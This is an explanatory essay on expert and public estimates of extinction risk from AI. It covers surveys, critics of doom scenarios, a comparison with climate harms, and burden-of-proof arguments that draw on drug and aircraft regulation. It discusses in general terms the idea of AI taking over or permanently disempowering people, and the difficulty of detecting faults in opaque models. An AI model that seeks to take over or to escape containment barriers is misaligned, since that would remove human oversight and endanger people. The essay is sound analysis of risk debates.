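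AI researchers tend to give a single personal probability, known as p(doom). Hubinger's was above 10 per cent within a decade. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, without giving a period. Klainerman also lists a figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's figure as below 0.01 per cent. These people are partly answering different questions because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, "doom" can mean extinction or permanent disempowerment. The same paper notes that the estimates are highly sensitive to assumptions about how AI will develop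 and how institutions will respond.

Under the IPCC's rules, the evidence about extinction from AI would count as limited and the agreement as low. A finding would therefore carry low confidence and probably no numerical probability. Low confidence doesn't mean low probability, but readers can't tell the two apart from a single percentage.

### What the surveys found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the best-known survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they asked each of 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues one of three similar questions about extinction. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) debated for months, and few people changed their minds.

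| Who answered | Number | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 661 | The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 655 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
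| AI specialists, 2022 | Some of 59 specialists | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |

Individual estimates varied widely. Between 41 and 51 per cent of the researchers, depending on the question, gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. In the tournament, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from less than one in a million to 37 per cent, even without the seven people who answered exactly zero. For the question in the first row, the median was 5 per cent but the mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. Expected harm depends on the mean, so someone who trusts all the respondents equally should use 16 per cent, while someone who thinks the extreme answers are careless will prefer the median of 5 per cent.

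Some of the answers are inconsistent. The median probability of extinction through a failure to control AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, though the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. The researchers also gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that they could do the same for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording.

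Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the questions' framing and of the organisers' funding links to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15 per cent of those contacted took part. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median, 5 per cent. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not skew the result, but it also suggests that 5 per cent may be what people say when they think something is unlikely but not impossible. AI Impacts treats the answers as rough estimates.

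The tournament's superforecasters have a better record in general, but not on AI. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI did so in July 2025. The institute found that forecasters who were more accurate on the early results were neither more nor less worried about the long-range risks than the others.

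Newer surveys use different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 4 per cent of those invited replied. Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that on the whole they are not. This need not contradict the earlier survey, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. This may be because reading that research makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read it.

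Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent among the audience at a Harvard event, compared with 5 per cent among researchers asked almost the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent from 241 AI models, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models' answers vary far less than people's, but this agreement can be misleading because it probably arises from the models being trained on much the same text.

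Disagreement on this scale shows that the available evidence does not settle the question and that many confident people must be badly wrong. It is not evidence that the truth lies in the middle or that the risk is small. Climate scientists also disagree about how much the planet will warm, but they can narrow the range with measurements.

### The case against extinction scenarios

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but objects that interviewers never asked how Hubinger reached his figure, which seems to Ball "plucked out of thin air". He would rather people worried about fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child sexual abuse material. He also repeats a warning from Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert who worked on the survey with O'Donovan, that talk of extinction may serve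 as a smokescreen for such harms.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) expects superintelligent machines eventually and grants, for the sake of argument, that they might want to take over. But he writes that someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person, and he has never seen a convincing account. He also thinks a decade of warnings about human extinction has enriched the leading AI companies, because investors take them as proof of how powerful the product is.

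In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis cites past predictions of disaster that proved wrong. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not support four billion people. It now supports over eight billion. These failures are a fair reason to distrust predictions of disaster in general, but some predicted disasters did not happen because people acted on the warning, as they did with the ozone layer. Lewis also considers nuclear war a real threat to humanity's existence.

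Marcus's objection is a good one against extinction in particular, but it doesn't rule out great harm short of that. McKibben (2026) mentions in *A human environmentalism* that Bill Gates thinks it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone and guesses at a billion deaths instead. People could also lose control of AI permanently without anyone being killed.

Those who fear AI also reply that the lack of a demonstrated mechanism is poor evidence of safety when the system is opaque. Whether a search that finds nothing should reassure people depends on how likely it was to find something. If the chance of a dangerous fault was p beforehand, and the search would detect such a fault with probability d, then

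chance of a fault after finding nothing = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 1.1 per cent if it would catch nine faults in ten, but only to 9.1 per cent if it would catch one in ten. Nobody knows what share of a real model's faults researchers can detect, so clean results should reassure people only a little. But a clean result never raises the chance above the starting 10 per cent. Opacity therefore preserves a fear that people already have reason to hold, but the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the break-ins of 2026.

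### Harms happening now

In *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, Prideaux (2026) describes a community gathering in autumn 2026. Floods in Nepal were already out of the headlines, but people crowded round a phone that showed a 10 per cent chance of extinction by AI.

Prideaux traces that figure to a misreading of Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and for 18 of these the average chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 was above 10 per cent if people took no new precautions. The highest, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5 per cent. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues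 warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. (Hubinger's 10 per cent, which did refer to extinction, was his own estimate.)

By this definition, climate change is already a catastrophe. Prideaux cites losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars and 96,893 deaths in one year from a single kind of climate harm. At that rate, almost half a million people would die in five years. Prideaux finds it galling that people accept such a threshold for AI so readily after demanding ever more proof from climate scientists for decades.

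The complaint about double standards is justified, but it doesn't show that concern about AI comes at the climate's expense. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about extinction from AI did not make people less worried about AI's present harms. That counts against the smokescreen argument, at least for public opinion. AI and climate change probably do compete for newspaper space, though nobody has tested this in the same way. The Star wrote in October that one of the two dangers had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation".

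Efforts against AI risk and climate change hardly compete for money. Marcus puts the total funding of the movement that warns of AI doom at perhaps a billion dollars. The world spent about $1.9 trillion on climate measures in 2023, according to the Climate Policy Initiative, so the movement's total would have covered less than five hours of that spending. McKibben still calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" to the world he loves, and he wants to shut down AI as well.

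How much attention each danger deserves also depends on what extra effort would achieve, and not knowing this can be a reason to do either more or less. The builder of a solar farm can estimate how much carbon dioxide it will avoid, but nobody can say how much another year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI. Money spent on that research might be wasted, or it might buy discoveries unusually cheaply because so few people have looked. In an essay in *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn 2026), the policy writer Oren Cass says that neither risk is a hoax, but that shouting about catastrophe and complacency together leave little room for practical measures. A person could reasonably put AI first because it might go wrong sooner, but that is a judgement about timing and doesn't follow from ignorance alone.

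### Who has to prove what

Ignorance does most to support the claim about caution, though only under certain conditions. Suppose a new system has an even chance of being safe, that releasing it gains 10 if it is and loses 8 if it isn't, and that a year's testing costs 1 and reveals the answer. Releasing it now is worth

(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 8) = 1

Testing first is worth (0.5 × 10) − 1, or 4, because the developer then releases only a safe system. But if the developer could withdraw a bad system quickly and lose only 1, immediate release would be worth 4.5, making it the better choice. Caution makes sense when the harm is hard to undo and people learn something during the delay, since a delay without learning only postpones the risk.

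Requiring tests first also means deciding who must do them. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The maker knows the product best, can pay for the tests and collects the profits, while patients bear the harm and can't judge the risk for themselves. Much the same is true of AI. The experts in Saeri's study considered developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public most exposed to them. Current Affairs states a blunter conclusion in the title *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

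Aircraft makers must meet an even stricter standard. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from flight records alone, they would need about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the rates of the individual parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can do this calculation because they understand how the aircraft works. Drug companies often don't know how a drug works, but they can run trials on patients with the condition it is meant to treat.

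AI developers can't yet add up the reliability of a model's parts or test everything people might ask of it, so a strict burden of proof could keep useful systems off the market indefinitely. Sick people would suffer if some of those systems would have led to cures. Regulators accept some risk in drugs, because otherwise they would approve hardly any. Economists disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable for AI. In 2024 Charles Jones of Stanford University calculated that one standard assumption about the value of extra income would justify a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very fast growth, while another common assumption would justify only a far smaller risk.

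For most of the history of fossil fuels, the burden of proof was on climate scientists to show that burning coal wasn't safe. Regulators could put the burden on AI developers instead, without demanding the impossible, by asking them to prove things about the barriers around a model, such as that it can't reach the internet during a test. People designed those barriers and can inspect them.
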